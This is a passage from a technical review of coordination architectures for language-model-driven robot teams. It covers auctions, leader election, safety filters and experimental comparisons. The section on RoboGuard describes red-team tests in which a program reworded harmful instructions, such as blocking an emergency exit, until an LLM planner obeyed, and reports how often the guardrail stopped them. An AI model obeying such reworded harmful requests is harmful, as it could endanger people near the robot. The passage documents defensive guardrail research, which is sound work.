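- They can carry out the actions that their planners accepted. This works only if those actions don't depend on the rejected ones. If R3 agrees to lift the pallet and R4 refuses, R3 cannot lift it alone.
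- They can use a fixed priority to settle the disputed part, but only if engineers have foreseen the dispute.

### An auction without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, use a fixed protocol to divide tasks among robots that have no central planner. In the simplest version, each robot takes at most one task:

1. **Bid.** Robot i calculates a score cᵢⱼ for each task j, for example from its distance and the task's urgency.
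2. **Choose.** The robot keeps a list of the highest bid it has seen for each task, yᵢⱼ, which starts at zero. If it has no task, it considers only those where cᵢⱼ > yᵢⱼ. It picks the one with its highest score and puts that score in the list.
3. **Exchange.** Neighbouring robots send each other their lists.
4. **Compare.** For each task, the robot keeps the highest value from its own list and the lists it received.
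5. **Give up.** If another robot has made a higher bid for its task, the robot drops the task and returns to step 2. A fixed rule, such as the lower robot number, settles ties.

Suppose R5 has joined R3 and R4 at the dock. There are three jobs for one robot each: lifting the left end of the pallet, lifting the right end, and carrying a box. The robots calculate these scores:

| Robot | Left end | Right end | Box |
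|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| R4 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| R5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

If every message arrives, the auction takes three rounds:

| Round | R3 | R4 | R5 | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 9 for the left end | Bids 8 for the left end | Bids 5 for the right end | R4 gives up the left end |
| 2 | Keeps the left end | Bids 6 for the right end | Keeps the right end | R5 gives up the right end |
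| 3 | Keeps the left end | Keeps the right end | Bids 4 for the box | No conflict is left |

The auction must end because no robot can outbid the highest score, R3's 9 for the left end. Once every robot has received that bid, R3's assignment to the left end is final. The same argument then applies to the highest score among the remaining robots and tasks. If a message needs at most *H* hops to cross the network, the auction takes at most *H* rounds for each task it assigns. Here all three robots can reach one another directly, so *H* is 1 and the limit is three rounds.

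The result is free of conflicts but not always the best. The scores add up to 19, whereas swapping R3 and R4 would give 20. Choi and colleagues proved that the total is always at least half of the best possible.

### Lost messages and lost robots

A single lost message usually only delays the auction. Suppose R4's message to R5 fails in round 2. R5 does not receive R4's bid of 6, so both robots hold the right end. In round 3, R3 passes the bid on and R5 gives up the right end. R5 then takes the box in round 4, one round late.

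If R5 loses contact completely, the conflict remains. R4 and R5 both drive to the right end of the pallet, and no robot carries the box.

In the original protocol, robots work in synchronised rounds, which are hard to maintain over an unreliable network. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) builds on a later version for robots whose messages do not arrive in sync.

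If R3 wins and its motor then fails, its bid of 9 stays on every list, and no other robot can beat that bid. R4 waits at the right end, and the pallet does not move. To prevent this, bids can expire unless the winner renews them every few seconds.

Brunet (2008), in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, explains that the robots agree on a task assignment rather than on a shared picture of the situation, so they can divide the work without a long discussion even if their maps differ. But a robot whose map is wrong can win a task that it cannot reach.

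A language model can influence the bids in an auction without running it. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, each simulated defender's model adjusted the bids for chasing intruders, and the auction then removed duplicate choices. With low authority, the model could only choose among prepared settings, rank the intruders and name up to three preferred tasks. With high authority, it could multiply the value of chasing an intruder by anything from 0 to 2. A zero removed that intruder from the robot's options, and with a low-cost model, more intruders got through.

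The auction cannot correct such a mistake. If all three models at the dock give the pallet a score of zero, no robot bids for it, and the protocol still ends without a conflict.

### Electing a leader

A team can also choose one of its members to coordinate the rest. DynaHMRC, the system from Yu and colleagues, has four stages:

1. **Self-description.** Each robot's model tells the team what its robot can do.
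2. **Proposals.** Each model suggests how to divide the work and writes a short speech about why its robot should lead.
3. **Election.** Each model votes for one robot. After a tie, all the models see the vote count and vote again. If three rounds produce no winner, a separate "referee" model chooses.
4. **Execution and reflection.** Each robot's model picks its own actions, with the leader's plan as a guide. At fixed intervals, every model summarises its progress, and the leader combines the summaries into a new plan.

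The vote prevents the team from following several plans at once. About 80% of elections had a winner after one round, and fewer than 4% needed the referee. On tasks that did not change, teams using Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a success rate of 85% with a leader and 72% without one.

The choice of leader seems to matter less than having a single plan. When Yu and colleagues replaced half of the votes with random ones, success on a packing task fell by at most six percentage points. Some of these comparisons had only nine runs, so they could easily miss a moderate effect.

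A leader's plan can also make robots too passive. Yu and colleagues describe a mobile robot with an arm that, because its job was to carry objects, waited for another robot to finish searching when it could have helped. Likewise, if the leader assigns R3 and R4 to lift the pallet, and R4 then breaks down, R5 may stay idle because lifting is not its job.

The robots elect a leader only once. Yu and colleagues tested teams that lost a robot without warning, but did not separate the runs in which that robot was the leader. In teams of three, the success rate was 85% when the drone dropped out and 63% when the mobile robot with an arm did. The mobile robot with an arm was the usual leader in most teams that included one, but it was also the only robot that could both drive and carry things. The results therefore don't show how much losing the leader lowered the success rate.

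### What a replacement leader needs

A new leader can take over only if the important information is stored somewhere other than on the old leader. In DynaHMRC, each robot has the leader's latest plan and normally its own last ten steps of actions, messages and results. Older steps can be lost, and in one failed run a robot went back to a table because its earlier visit was no longer in its memory.

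A longer memory does not reliably help. On the packing task, keeping 15 steps instead of 10 raised the fine-tuned model's success rate from 80% to 85% when the goals stayed the same, but lowered it from 69% to 59% when the goals changed. Yu and colleagues think the old goals distracted the model.

A short record of the current situation would be more useful than a long history. For the warehouse, it should contain:

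- the team's goals, and the evidence that each finished one is really finished;
- each robot's abilities and current job;
- reservations, such as R1's for the aisle;
- areas that are closed to robots;
- the number of the current leader's term.

Without the reservation, a new leader could send R2 into the aisle while R1 is still inside. The term number protects against orders from an old leader that returns. It goes up by one at each election, and every order includes it. If R3 led the team in term 4 and R5 leads in term 5, robots that have learned of the change ignore any further orders from R3.

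The majority rule for replacing a leader can also protect this record. If each update must reach four of the six robots before it takes effect, and a new leader needs four votes, at least two of the voters will have the latest update and can pass it to the new leader.

### Distance filters depend on sensors and brakes

Below the planners, a collision-avoidance filter changes any command that would break the barrier condition described earlier. The filter's safety guarantee is proved for a model of the robots, so it holds in a real warehouse only if the model matches the real robots closely enough.

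Brakes are one reason why it might not. A robot travelling at speed *v* covers this distance before it stops:

s = vt + v²/(2b)

Here *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *b* is how quickly they slow the robot. At 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, R1 needs 1.05 metres to stop. If a heavy load halves *b*, it needs 1.8 metres. A filter still set for the lighter robot could start braking 1.05 metres from a worker, and R1 would hit him at about 1.1 metres a second.

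The filter also relies on measured positions. If each robot's position can be wrong by 20 centimetres, two robots may be 40 centimetres closer than the filter calculates, so the minimum distance has to include that margin. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, the filter uses the true positions of all the simulated agents, which no real sensor can provide.

That filter also stops protecting a defender from the intruder it is chasing, because the defender has to reach the intruder. Warehouse robots need a similar exception to touch a pallet. If the planner decides which object is the pallet, it could mistake a kneeling worker for one and turn off the worker's protection. A separate sensor should therefore confirm that the object is a pallet before the filter allows contact.

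### Rules in temporal logic

Distance is only one safety rule. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which can also check where a robot goes and in what order it acts. It writes its rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Three examples for the warehouse are:

- G ¬enter(closed area): R2 never enters the closed area.
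- ¬enter(aisle) U permit(aisle): R2 stays out of the aisle until it has a permit.
- F at(charger): R2 reaches the charger at some point.

G stands for "always", F for "eventually", U for "until" and ¬ for "not". RoboGuard works in two stages:

1. A language model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, together with a description of the robot and a map of its surroundings. It reasons about each rule and writes specific ones in temporal logic. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of a rule.
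2. A conventional program turns these rules into a state machine and runs the planner's actions through it one by one. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies the rules from the first stage, but not that those rules are right. In tests, some failures occurred because the model missed a rule, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

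The RoboGuard tests used seven harmful instructions, including one to block an emergency exit, and a program that reworded them until the planner obeyed. In simulation, the planner carried out 92.3% of the harmful requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests in the main test, and the robot still completed every harmless task.

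These results concern deliberate attacks on one robot. Without the rewording, the simulated planner already refused almost 99% of the harmful requests, so the improvement is weak evidence about ordinary planning mistakes.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one real-world demonstration, RoboGuard had no rule about people at first because the robot had not yet found anyone. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a rule that kept the robot away from them. If the camera had missed the person, the plan would have passed the safety check.

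### Checks that run as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safety check for single robots. Before each action, a vision-language model looks at the scene and at similar past cases, then writes short conditions in Python for when the action would be dangerous. For "turn on the microwave", one condition might be that there is a fork inside. A Python program evaluates the conditions and blocks the action if any is true.

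The system also checks the order of actions. At the start of a task, the model can write three types of rule:

- one action must come before another, such as removing the fork before turning on the microwave;
- one action must follow another within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove;
- one action must follow another immediately.

If the robot breaks such a rule, the system inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue.

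The tests used three types of planner in a simulated home, all based on GPT-4o. The table gives averages for immediate dangers, such as pouring water on a laptop:

| Check | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules written by people | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

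ThinkSafe stopped most dangerous tasks but also most harmless ones. A warehouse safety check would have the same problem if it constantly stopped R3 and R4 on their way to the pallet.

RoboSafe did much worse when the danger came from the order of actions, raising the share of safe plans only from 10% to 37%. In a physical demonstration, a robot arm stopped before completing two dangerous actions.

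The reported time to check and carry out an action is 0.15 seconds. That is so short that it probably leaves out the call to the vision-language model, and a real robot might have to wait much longer.

Other designs divide the job differently. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists PROTEA, in which a separate language model judges the plan, and LogicGuard, which uses temporal logic. Both were tested only in simulation. SafeGate, which uses a logic-solving program, was also tested on a real robot.

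### Proofs and tests

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, point out that guarantees depend on how closely the model matches the real robot and on how much computation is feasible. A more realistic model makes a proof more useful but usually harder to obtain. For the methods here, the proofs cover only part of what a safe team needs:

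| Method | What the proof covers | What it assumes | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance filter | Robots stay a minimum distance apart | Accurate positions, predictable brakes and at least one command that satisfies every constraint | Sensors and brakes under real loads |
| Consensus auction | No two robots keep the same task | Messages get through, and scores stay fixed during the auction | Whether the scores reflect what matters |
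| RoboGuard | The plan satisfies the written rules | The robot carries out the plan as written | Whether the map is accurate and the rules are right |
| HMAS-2, DynaHMRC and RoboSafe | No safety guarantee | – | The whole method |

Guarantees for the individual methods do not automatically extend to the combined system. RoboGuard may approve a route through the aisle, and the distance filter may then stop R1 halfway. The plan satisfies RoboGuard's rules and the filter prevents a collision, but neither proof shows that R1 will leave the aisle before its battery runs out.

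### When every robot obeys its rules and the exit stays blocked

Suppose a pallet is blocking a warehouse's fire exit, and each robot has a perfect check for four rules: keep your distance, stay out of closed areas, never lift more than you can carry, and never stop in front of an exit. R3 and R4 each leave the pallet where it is because neither can lift it alone, and R5 and R6 are busy elsewhere. The exit stays blocked even though no robot has broken a rule.

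Most safety rules for a single robot forbid something, so a robot or a whole team can satisfy them by standing still. A rule such as "Clear the exit within five minutes" requires at least one robot to act, but the checks on individual robots do not assign that job to any of them.

A rule that keeps robots away from the exit, as in RoboGuard's exit test, would stop R3 from parking there, but it would not move a pallet already there. If the rule were too broad, it would also stop R3 and R4 from reaching the pallet.

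RoboSafe can require one action to follow another, but the rule applies only after the robot itself takes the first action. If a person left the pallet there, the rule does not apply.

Giving every robot the rule "clear the exit" would not solve the problem either. R3 cannot clear the exit alone, and if all six robots tried, they would abandon their other work and get in one another's way. The team needs one shared rule and a way to assign two robots to the job.

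Some rules therefore need a check that covers the whole team:

| Rule | Can one robot check it? | What a team check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from people | Yes, if its sensors work | – |
| Stay out of a closed area | Yes, if its map is current | – |
| Only one robot may be in the aisle | No | A reservation for the aisle |
| Robots on a lift may weigh at most 500 kg together | No | The weight of every robot on the lift |
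| Two robots must lift the pallet together | No | A confirmation from both before either starts |
| The exit must be clear within five minutes | No | A clock and a sensor that can see the exit |

The last check should inspect the exit itself. If it relies on the planner's record, it will pass whenever the planner wrongly marks the task complete while the pallet is still at the exit.

### Does a team check become a new single point of failure?

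A program that controls access to the aisle can stop the whole team, as a central planner can. It can be far simpler, though, because it only grants or refuses reservations and never chooses a route or sends a robot towards a worker. Engineers can test such a small program much more thoroughly than a language model.

The effect of the program stopping depends on the rule. The aisle rule can require robots to stay out unless they have a reservation, so that a failure halts traffic but does not cause a collision. R1's reservation must last until R1 has left the aisle, because a time limit that expired halfway could let R2 in or leave R1 without permission to move. R2 needs another way to get help if its battery is running low.

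For the fire exit, a missing alarm is more dangerous. If the checking program stops, no robot receives an alarm, and the exit may stay blocked for hours. An independent alarm can guard against this by calling a person unless it receives a new "exit clear" signal every minute. A failed sensor, program or network connection then causes a false alarm instead of letting a blocked exit go unnoticed.

The exit alarm is also easier to duplicate than the aisle reservation program. If two alarms disagree, a person makes an unnecessary trip, but two reservation programs that disagree may send R1 and R2 into the aisle from opposite ends. To prevent this, the programs would have to agree on each reservation before granting it, and if they lost contact, at least one would have to stop granting reservations.

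## Experiments that compare central, decentralised and hybrid control

Several studies have compared whole architectures, and their results differ on which is best. In one study, robots that planned by dialogue came last. In another, a decentralised team beat a central planner by about 40 percentage points in some tests. Much of the difference comes from what each study gave its planners and what it left out.

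### Four simulated tasks with GPT-4

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested the four architectures described at the start: a central planner, dialogue, dialogue with a central starting plan, and a central plan that the robots' planners can reject. In the two box-moving tasks, each robot was an arm fixed in one cell of a grid, and teams had 4, 8, 16 or 32 arms. The warehouse and lifting tasks had teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10. Each architecture had ten runs per team size, or 40 per task. These are the success rates:

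| Task | Dialogue | Dialogue with a starting plan | Central planner | Central planner with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes between cells | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| The same, with room for one box at each corner | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes together | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the warehouse, where the 95% confidence interval with 40 runs is about 7–29% for the central planner and 47–76% for the version with feedback. In the first task, the two differ by only three runs. The central planner nearly matched the version with feedback in small teams but fell behind as teams grew. In the warehouse, it did worse at every team size.

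Short context limits hurt dialogue most. This version of GPT-4 could process only 8,192 tokens at a time, and a run failed if the text exceeded this limit. The planners often repeated one another, which made every later prompt longer. In the lifting task, successful runs with dialogue used about 50 times as many tokens as those with a central planner.

Current models would rarely hit that limit, but they might still repeat themselves until they ran out of rounds. In the version with feedback, adding past dialogue to the past states and actions in the prompts also lowered success, from 57.5% to 32.5% in the second box-moving task and from 62.5% to 52.5% in the warehouse. The researchers capped the prompts at 3,500 tokens, so the dialogue probably pushed out older steps that the planners needed.

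Dialogue was also at a disadvantage because the planners all had complete information and so had no private facts to share. The central planner received the same information without waiting for reports or losing any.

The version with feedback may have succeeded partly because of extra checking. In the lifting task, it made about 15 times as many model calls as the central planner. Chen and colleagues did not test a central planner that used the same number of calls to check its own plan, so the results do not show how much the robots' separate planners contributed.

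The choice of model mattered at least as much as the architecture. With GPT-3.5, the version with feedback succeeded in 10% of warehouse runs and 20% of lifting runs, lower rates than the plain central planner achieved with GPT-4.

The architectures differed less in a small test in a more realistic 3D simulation. With three or six robot arms, the central planner completed all ten runs in each setting, with or without feedback. With six arms, it needed about a third more steps without feedback than with it. The test did not include dialogue.

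### A decentralised team with a leader

DynaHMRC, the system from Yu and colleagues, gives each robot its own planner and has the team elect a leader. They compared it with the central system COHERENT on packing, sorting and sandwich-making in simulated homes. In some runs, the goals changed or an area closed after five steps. The table gives the success rates:

| Team and conditions | COHERENT | DynaHMRC with GPT-4o | DynaHMRC with a fine-tuned model |
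|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, nothing changes | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| Two robots, goals change | 61% | 86% | 76% |
| Three robots, nothing changes | 53% | 80% | 78% |
| Three robots, goals change | 36% | 74% | 69% |
| Three robots, an area closes | 62% | 78% | 96% |
| Four robots, nothing changes | 56% | 86% | 96% |
| Four robots, goals change | 56% | 90% | 96% |
| Four robots, an area closes | 74% | 92% | 100% |

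The GPT-4o column is the fairer comparison, because COHERENT also used GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues trained the other model, which has 4 billion parameters, on about 30,000 decisions from tasks in the same benchmark, so its results reflect that training as well as the architecture.

DynaHMRC with GPT-4o also did better than COHERENT in seven of eight tests in which a robot joined or left the team. The exception was a team of four that lost its drone, where DynaHMRC succeeded in 41% of runs and COHERENT in 52%.

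COHERENT's robots spent much of their time waiting. In teams of four with fixed goals, its runs averaged 6.6 actions other than waiting, compared with 15.5 for DynaHMRC with GPT-4o. The run with the missing fork, described earlier, shows how one false entry can cause such waiting.

These results favour giving each robot its own planner, but they don't show that a team can work without central coordination, because DynaHMRC's leader collects every robot's summary and keeps revising the plan. That makes DynaHMRC close to hybrid control. When nothing changed during the task, removing reports on whether actions had worked cut the fine-tuned model's success rate to 52%, a much larger drop than removing the leader caused.

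The version of COHERENT in this comparison also seems to differ from the original. Yu and colleagues describe a planner that commands every robot at every step and keeps the complete history, while the original commands one robot at a time and keeps only the last five rounds. A shorter history might have helped the central planner, so the comparison may understate how well a good central planner can perform.

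Changing the model inside DynaHMRC affected the success rate more than changing the architecture did. On tasks where conditions stayed the same throughout, DynaHMRC succeeded 37% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 76% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82% with GPT-4o. A poor model could easily have made this decentralised system look worse than COHERENT.

The comparison also included a conventional central program that searched through the robots' joint actions. On packing tasks of medium difficulty, it succeeded in 67% of runs with two robots, 22% with three and none with four, as the number of joint actions grew. Language models avoid that search, but they aren't guaranteed to find a good plan.

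On three real robots, DynaHMRC completed five of eight trials with GPT-4o and all eight with the fine-tuned model. CoELA, another decentralised system, completed four. The physical trials did not include COHERENT, so they do not compare central with decentralised control.

### Defending a perimeter over a poor network

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* added limited sight and unreliable messages, which Chen's tests had left out. Four simulated defenders protected a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. A defender could stop an intruder by reaching it, which put both out of action. Each defender could see only part of the arena and depended on its teammates' messages for the rest.

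All the agents used a low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and made one decision per second. The study compared three teams:

- **Commander:** one defender's model assigned a task to every defender.
- **Consensus:** each defender scored its possible tasks with a fixed formula, its model adjusted the scores, and the auction described earlier settled who did what.
- **Independent:** each defender used the same scores but took its own best task, without an auction.

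The experiment ran 900 episodes, covering every combination of three teams, two intruder counts, five network conditions and 30 starting positions. Excluding the condition with false reports, the consensus team let an intruder through in 15% of episodes, the independent team in 29% and the commander team in 32%. The consensus team's rate was 17 percentage points below the commander team's (95% confidence interval 9 to 24) and 14 points below the independent team's (6 to 22). The commander and independent teams were too close to rank.

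Almost all of the difference came from episodes with four intruders, where the breach rates were 23% for the consensus team, 53% for the commander team and 54% for the independent team. With two intruders, the rates were 7%, 10% and 3%. Four defenders can cover two intruders even if two defenders chase the same one, so agreement matters less.

The next table gives the breach rate in each condition. The brackets show the percentage-point change from a perfect network and its 95% confidence interval.

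| Network | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| 30% of messages lost at random | 23% (−2; −16 to +13) | 17% (+2; −13 to +17) | 25% (+2; −11 to +14) |
| Same average loss, in bursts | 35% (+10; −6 to +26) | 15% (0; −15 to +15) | 32% (+8; −6 to +23) |
| Limited radio range | 43% (+18; +1 to +36) | 13% (−2; −13 to +10) | 35% (+12; −3 to +26) |
| One defender sends false positions | 37% (+12; −4 to +27) | 20% (+5; −6 to +16) | 27% (+3; −14 to +21) |

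Only the commander team's increase under limited radio range has an interval that excludes zero. Burst loss and false reports may also hurt a commander team more than an auction team, but 30 starting positions are too few to be sure.

### What the auction changed

The consensus and independent teams give the cleanest comparison in the study because they differ only in the auction and the prompt that describes it. The researchers checked once a second whether two or more defenders had committed to the same task. On a perfect network, they found this in none of the 2,035 checks of the consensus team and in 68% of checks of the independent team. While several defenders chased one intruder, other intruders got through. Outside the falsified-report condition, the independent team left a known intruder unpursued 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the consensus team.

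Duplicates reappeared when radio range was limited, because defenders that could not exchange bids could not settle conflicts. Duplicates appeared in 27% of the consensus team's checks and 48% of the independent team's. Yet the consensus team's breach rate hardly changed, so duplicates alone do not determine the outcome.

The commander team had almost no duplicates, but it rarely looked for intruders. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks the commander assigned were scouting, and intruders went unseen for 59% of their time, compared with 41% against the consensus team.

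This difference may come from the scoring formula rather than from central control. The formula gives scouting a value in advance, and the researchers had tuned it so that spare defenders would search. The commander chose from a list of similar tasks without those scores. A central program could use the same formula, but none of the three teams did. No team used the formula and auction without a language model either, so the study does not show how much the models contributed to the consensus team's success.

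Limited radio range affected the commander team most, even though its defenders stayed in contact more often. They formed one connected network 61% of the time, compared with 14% for the consensus team. But only 61% of the commander's orders to switch tasks reached the defenders. A defender in the consensus team could still act on its own scores when it lost contact.

The simulation made this easier by giving every defender the exact positions of its teammates, even those it could not reach by radio. R5 would not have the exact positions of R3 and R4 if the link to the dock failed.

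### More authority and stronger models

When the low-cost model was given more authority and set the formula's weights itself, the consensus team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%, an increase of 38 points (confidence interval 30 to 45). Once the model knew of one intruder, it put too little weight on guarding and searching the rest of the area. The auction was the same as before, but it could not correct bad scores, and this team did worse than the commander team.

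A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, removed most of these differences. On a perfect network with four intruders, three arrangements had almost the same result:

| Arrangement | Episodes with a breach |
|---|---|
| Consensus, low-cost model with little authority | 7 of 30 |
| Consensus, stronger model with more authority | 7 of 30 |
| Commander, stronger model | 8 of 30 |
| Commander, low-cost model | 14 of 30 |
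| Consensus, low-cost model with more authority | 23 of 30 |

The stronger commander also coped better with false reports. Intruders breached its region in 4 of 60 episodes with false reports, compared with 22 of 60 for the low-cost commander, a difference of 30 percentage points (18 to 42). The false reports shifted one intruder's reported position by a fixed distance and never came from the commander itself, so these episodes don't show what happens when the commander is faulty.

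Pausing the simulation during each model call helped the slower model. A call took a median of 2.0 seconds with the low-cost model and 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 0.1 seconds passed in the simulation. At the scale the researchers suggest, an intruder flying at 20 metres a second would cover 114 metres during one call to the slower model. In a real 40-second episode, GPT-6.1 Sol could make about seven decisions instead of 40.

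The time limit may also have lowered the breach rates. With four intruders, half of the episodes without a breach ended with an intruder still active, and most of those intruders were still approaching the region.

Both architectures also made the same visual error. In one test, the researchers showed the models pictures of the intruders disguised as birds. GPT-6.1 Sol ignored them in 61% of its decisions as commander and 59% in the consensus team. A one-sentence warning that intruders might look like birds reduced these rates to 25% and 0%, respectively. Each team had only five episodes per condition, but the result fits the earlier point that distributing decisions does not help when every planner makes the same mistake.

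### Error amplification among software agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures in 260 configurations of software agents, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams had the same total computing budget as a single agent. In the central system, one model directed the other agents and combined their work. The decentralised agents debated, the hybrid system combined both methods, and the independent agents had no contact with each other.

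The study is often relevant to robot teams because of one result: independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and centrally directed agents only 4.4 times. These figures do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. A simpler measure compares failed tasks:

error amplification = failure rate of the team / failure rate of a single agent

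By this measure, the factors were only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails half its tasks, a factor of 1.2 means the team fails 60% of them.

The independent agents also had no way to catch errors, because a program joined their answers without comparing them. Their high figure shows the effect of having no check. A central planner, a debate or a fixed protocol might each provide one.

The best architecture depended on the task, as these average success rates show:

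| Task | Single agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

Agents can research different parts of a financial analysis at the same time, but making an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the previous one. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item. When a central system divided the same job among three agents, two of them did unnecessary work that used up budget the team needed for the task.

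The equal budget makes the comparison fair for software but less suitable for robots. Six robots with onboard computers have more computing power than one, and one robot cannot lift the pallet no matter how much computation its planner uses. The single agent in this study is closer to a central robot planner than the "central" system is, because one model makes all its decisions.

In experiments that did not involve robots, Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of their results to predict the best architecture for new configurations, and were right in 87% of cases. The model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at ranking architectures than at predicting how well they will work.

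### Covering an area when robots fail

Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of controlling ground robots that had to cover an entire area. The robots did not use language models. The methods were random movement, decentralised control with beacons, a hybrid with a self-organising hierarchy, central formation control, and routes fixed in advance. Drones acted as supervisors or beacons in every method except random movement.

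The more central methods covered the area much more completely and evenly, and finished sooner. The researchers then varied the team size from 4 to 16 ground robots and made 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of them fail. Decentralised methods lost less performance when robots failed and gained more when the team grew, but only enough to match the more central methods.

If R5 breaks down, a central planner can give its work to R6, but nobody reassigns the work if the planner itself breaks down. Jamshidpey and colleagues left supervisor failures for future research, so their results provide little evidence about the main weakness of central control.

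### Why the results disagree

The word "central" covers quite different systems in these studies, and so does "decentralised":

| Study | Central system | Main alternative | Information | Settling conflicts in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One model chooses every action | Dialogue | Every planner has all of it | More dialogue |
| Yu and colleagues | One model commands every robot | One planner per robot, with a leader | Each robot has its own observations and messages | The leader's plan and messages |
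| *Consensus Within, Competition Between* | One defender assigns every task | One planner per defender | Each defender has its own sightings and the messages that arrive | An auction |
| Kim and colleagues | One model directs other agents | Debate | Each agent has its own findings and messages | More debate |

The first and third studies seem to contradict each other largely because their robots resolved conflicts differently. Chen's robots had to talk until they agreed, and often failed. The consensus team used an auction that always ends if the messages get through. Both teams were decentralised, but only Chen's depended on language models to reach agreement. The poor result for dialogue is therefore no reason to reject decentralised control with a fixed protocol.

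The ranking can also depend on what each planner knows. Planning on the robot loses its main advantage when every planner has the full state, but dividing the state among planners without good communication creates conflicts. In Ilin and Richtárik's routing test, described earlier, separate planners stopped causing collisions once they were told about their conflicts.

A reliable network matters most when robots depend on orders. Chen's planners exchanged every message perfectly, so those tests could not show what happens when an order is lost. Other tests limited the robots' radio range, and the team with a commander was affected most. This problem matters less in a warehouse with reliable radio coverage than for a team searching a damaged building.

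Model strength can hide or exaggerate the differences between architectures. A stronger model brought the commander's performance close to that of the best consensus team, while a weak model with too much authority made the consensus team perform worst of all. Results from GPT-4 in 2023 therefore don't reliably indicate how large these differences would be with current models.

None of the three robot studies with language models fully counted planning time. Their simulations advanced in steps or paused while the models planned. A central planner with a long queue and a team in a long dialogue could both do worse in a warehouse where activity continues during planning, and their ranking would depend on which delay was longer.

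### How rarely the studies counted collisions

Most of these experiments measured task completion rather than harm. Chen and colleagues did not report how many of their failed runs ended in a collision. Yu and colleagues measured success, steps and messages, and left local obstacle avoidance out of their simulation. Jamshidpey and colleagues measured coverage and speed.

The main perimeter experiment measured breaches, and a safety filter with perfect position data helped keep the defenders apart. In a smaller test, the researchers counted collisions with a bird and two civilian drones, which they added to each episode and the models had to recognise from pictures. Across 15 episodes, three teams with the low-cost model lost 12 defenders in these collisions, 11 of them with civilian drones. Each team lost between three and five, so there was no clear difference between the commander and the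 auction. Teams with the stronger model lost none.

None of the studies measured injuries. Success rates also don't reflect how serious a failure is, so leaving a box in storage counts the same as leaving a pallet across the fire exit.

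## How to choose and test an architecture for a given job

Engineers can choose a robot team's architecture separately for dividing up tasks, deciding which robot goes first, controlling motion and stopping in an emergency.

### Five questions for each function

| | Task allocation | Right of way | Motion | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast must the decision be? | Seconds to minutes | About a second | A fraction of a second | A fraction of a second |
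| What if the link fails? | Robots can often finish their current jobs | Robots outside the aisle can wait | Nothing should change | Each robot must still be able to stop itself |
| How much do the robots depend on each other? | A lot, if a job needs two robots | Completely, because both need the same answer | Only on robots nearby | Completely, if they share a load |
| How far does one error reach? | The whole team | Every robot that needs the aisle | One robot and whatever is near it | A missed stop affects one place, and a false alarm can halt the team |
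| Is it safe to stop and wait? | Yes, unless a job is urgent | Outside the aisle, but not always inside | Usually | Usually, but not across an escape route |

Language models are too slow to control motion or emergency stops, so each robot needs its own fast controller and must be able to stop without receiving a message. Robots that carry a load together also need a direct link to each other, because if one stops and another drives on, the load may fall.

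Two robots must agree on which has right of way, and a simple program can decide this. Choosing how to allocate tasks is harder, because a language model has enough time to do it but a mistake can misdirect the whole team.

### The case for conventional planners

One view is that a conventional program, rather than a language model, should allocate tasks. The model would only turn an instruction such as "clear the exit before the three o'clock delivery" into a goal, a deadline and the number of robots needed, and the program would then choose the robots.

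Six robots can be assigned to six one-robot jobs in only 720 ways. A program can score all of them in well under a second and pick the best. It also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data, which makes it much easier to test.

The strongest evidence comes from two experiments described earlier, which varied how much the language model decided. Su and colleagues' factory robots did far better when a conventional program took over most of the scheduling, and the perimeter team did far worse when a low-cost model had more control over the auction's scores.

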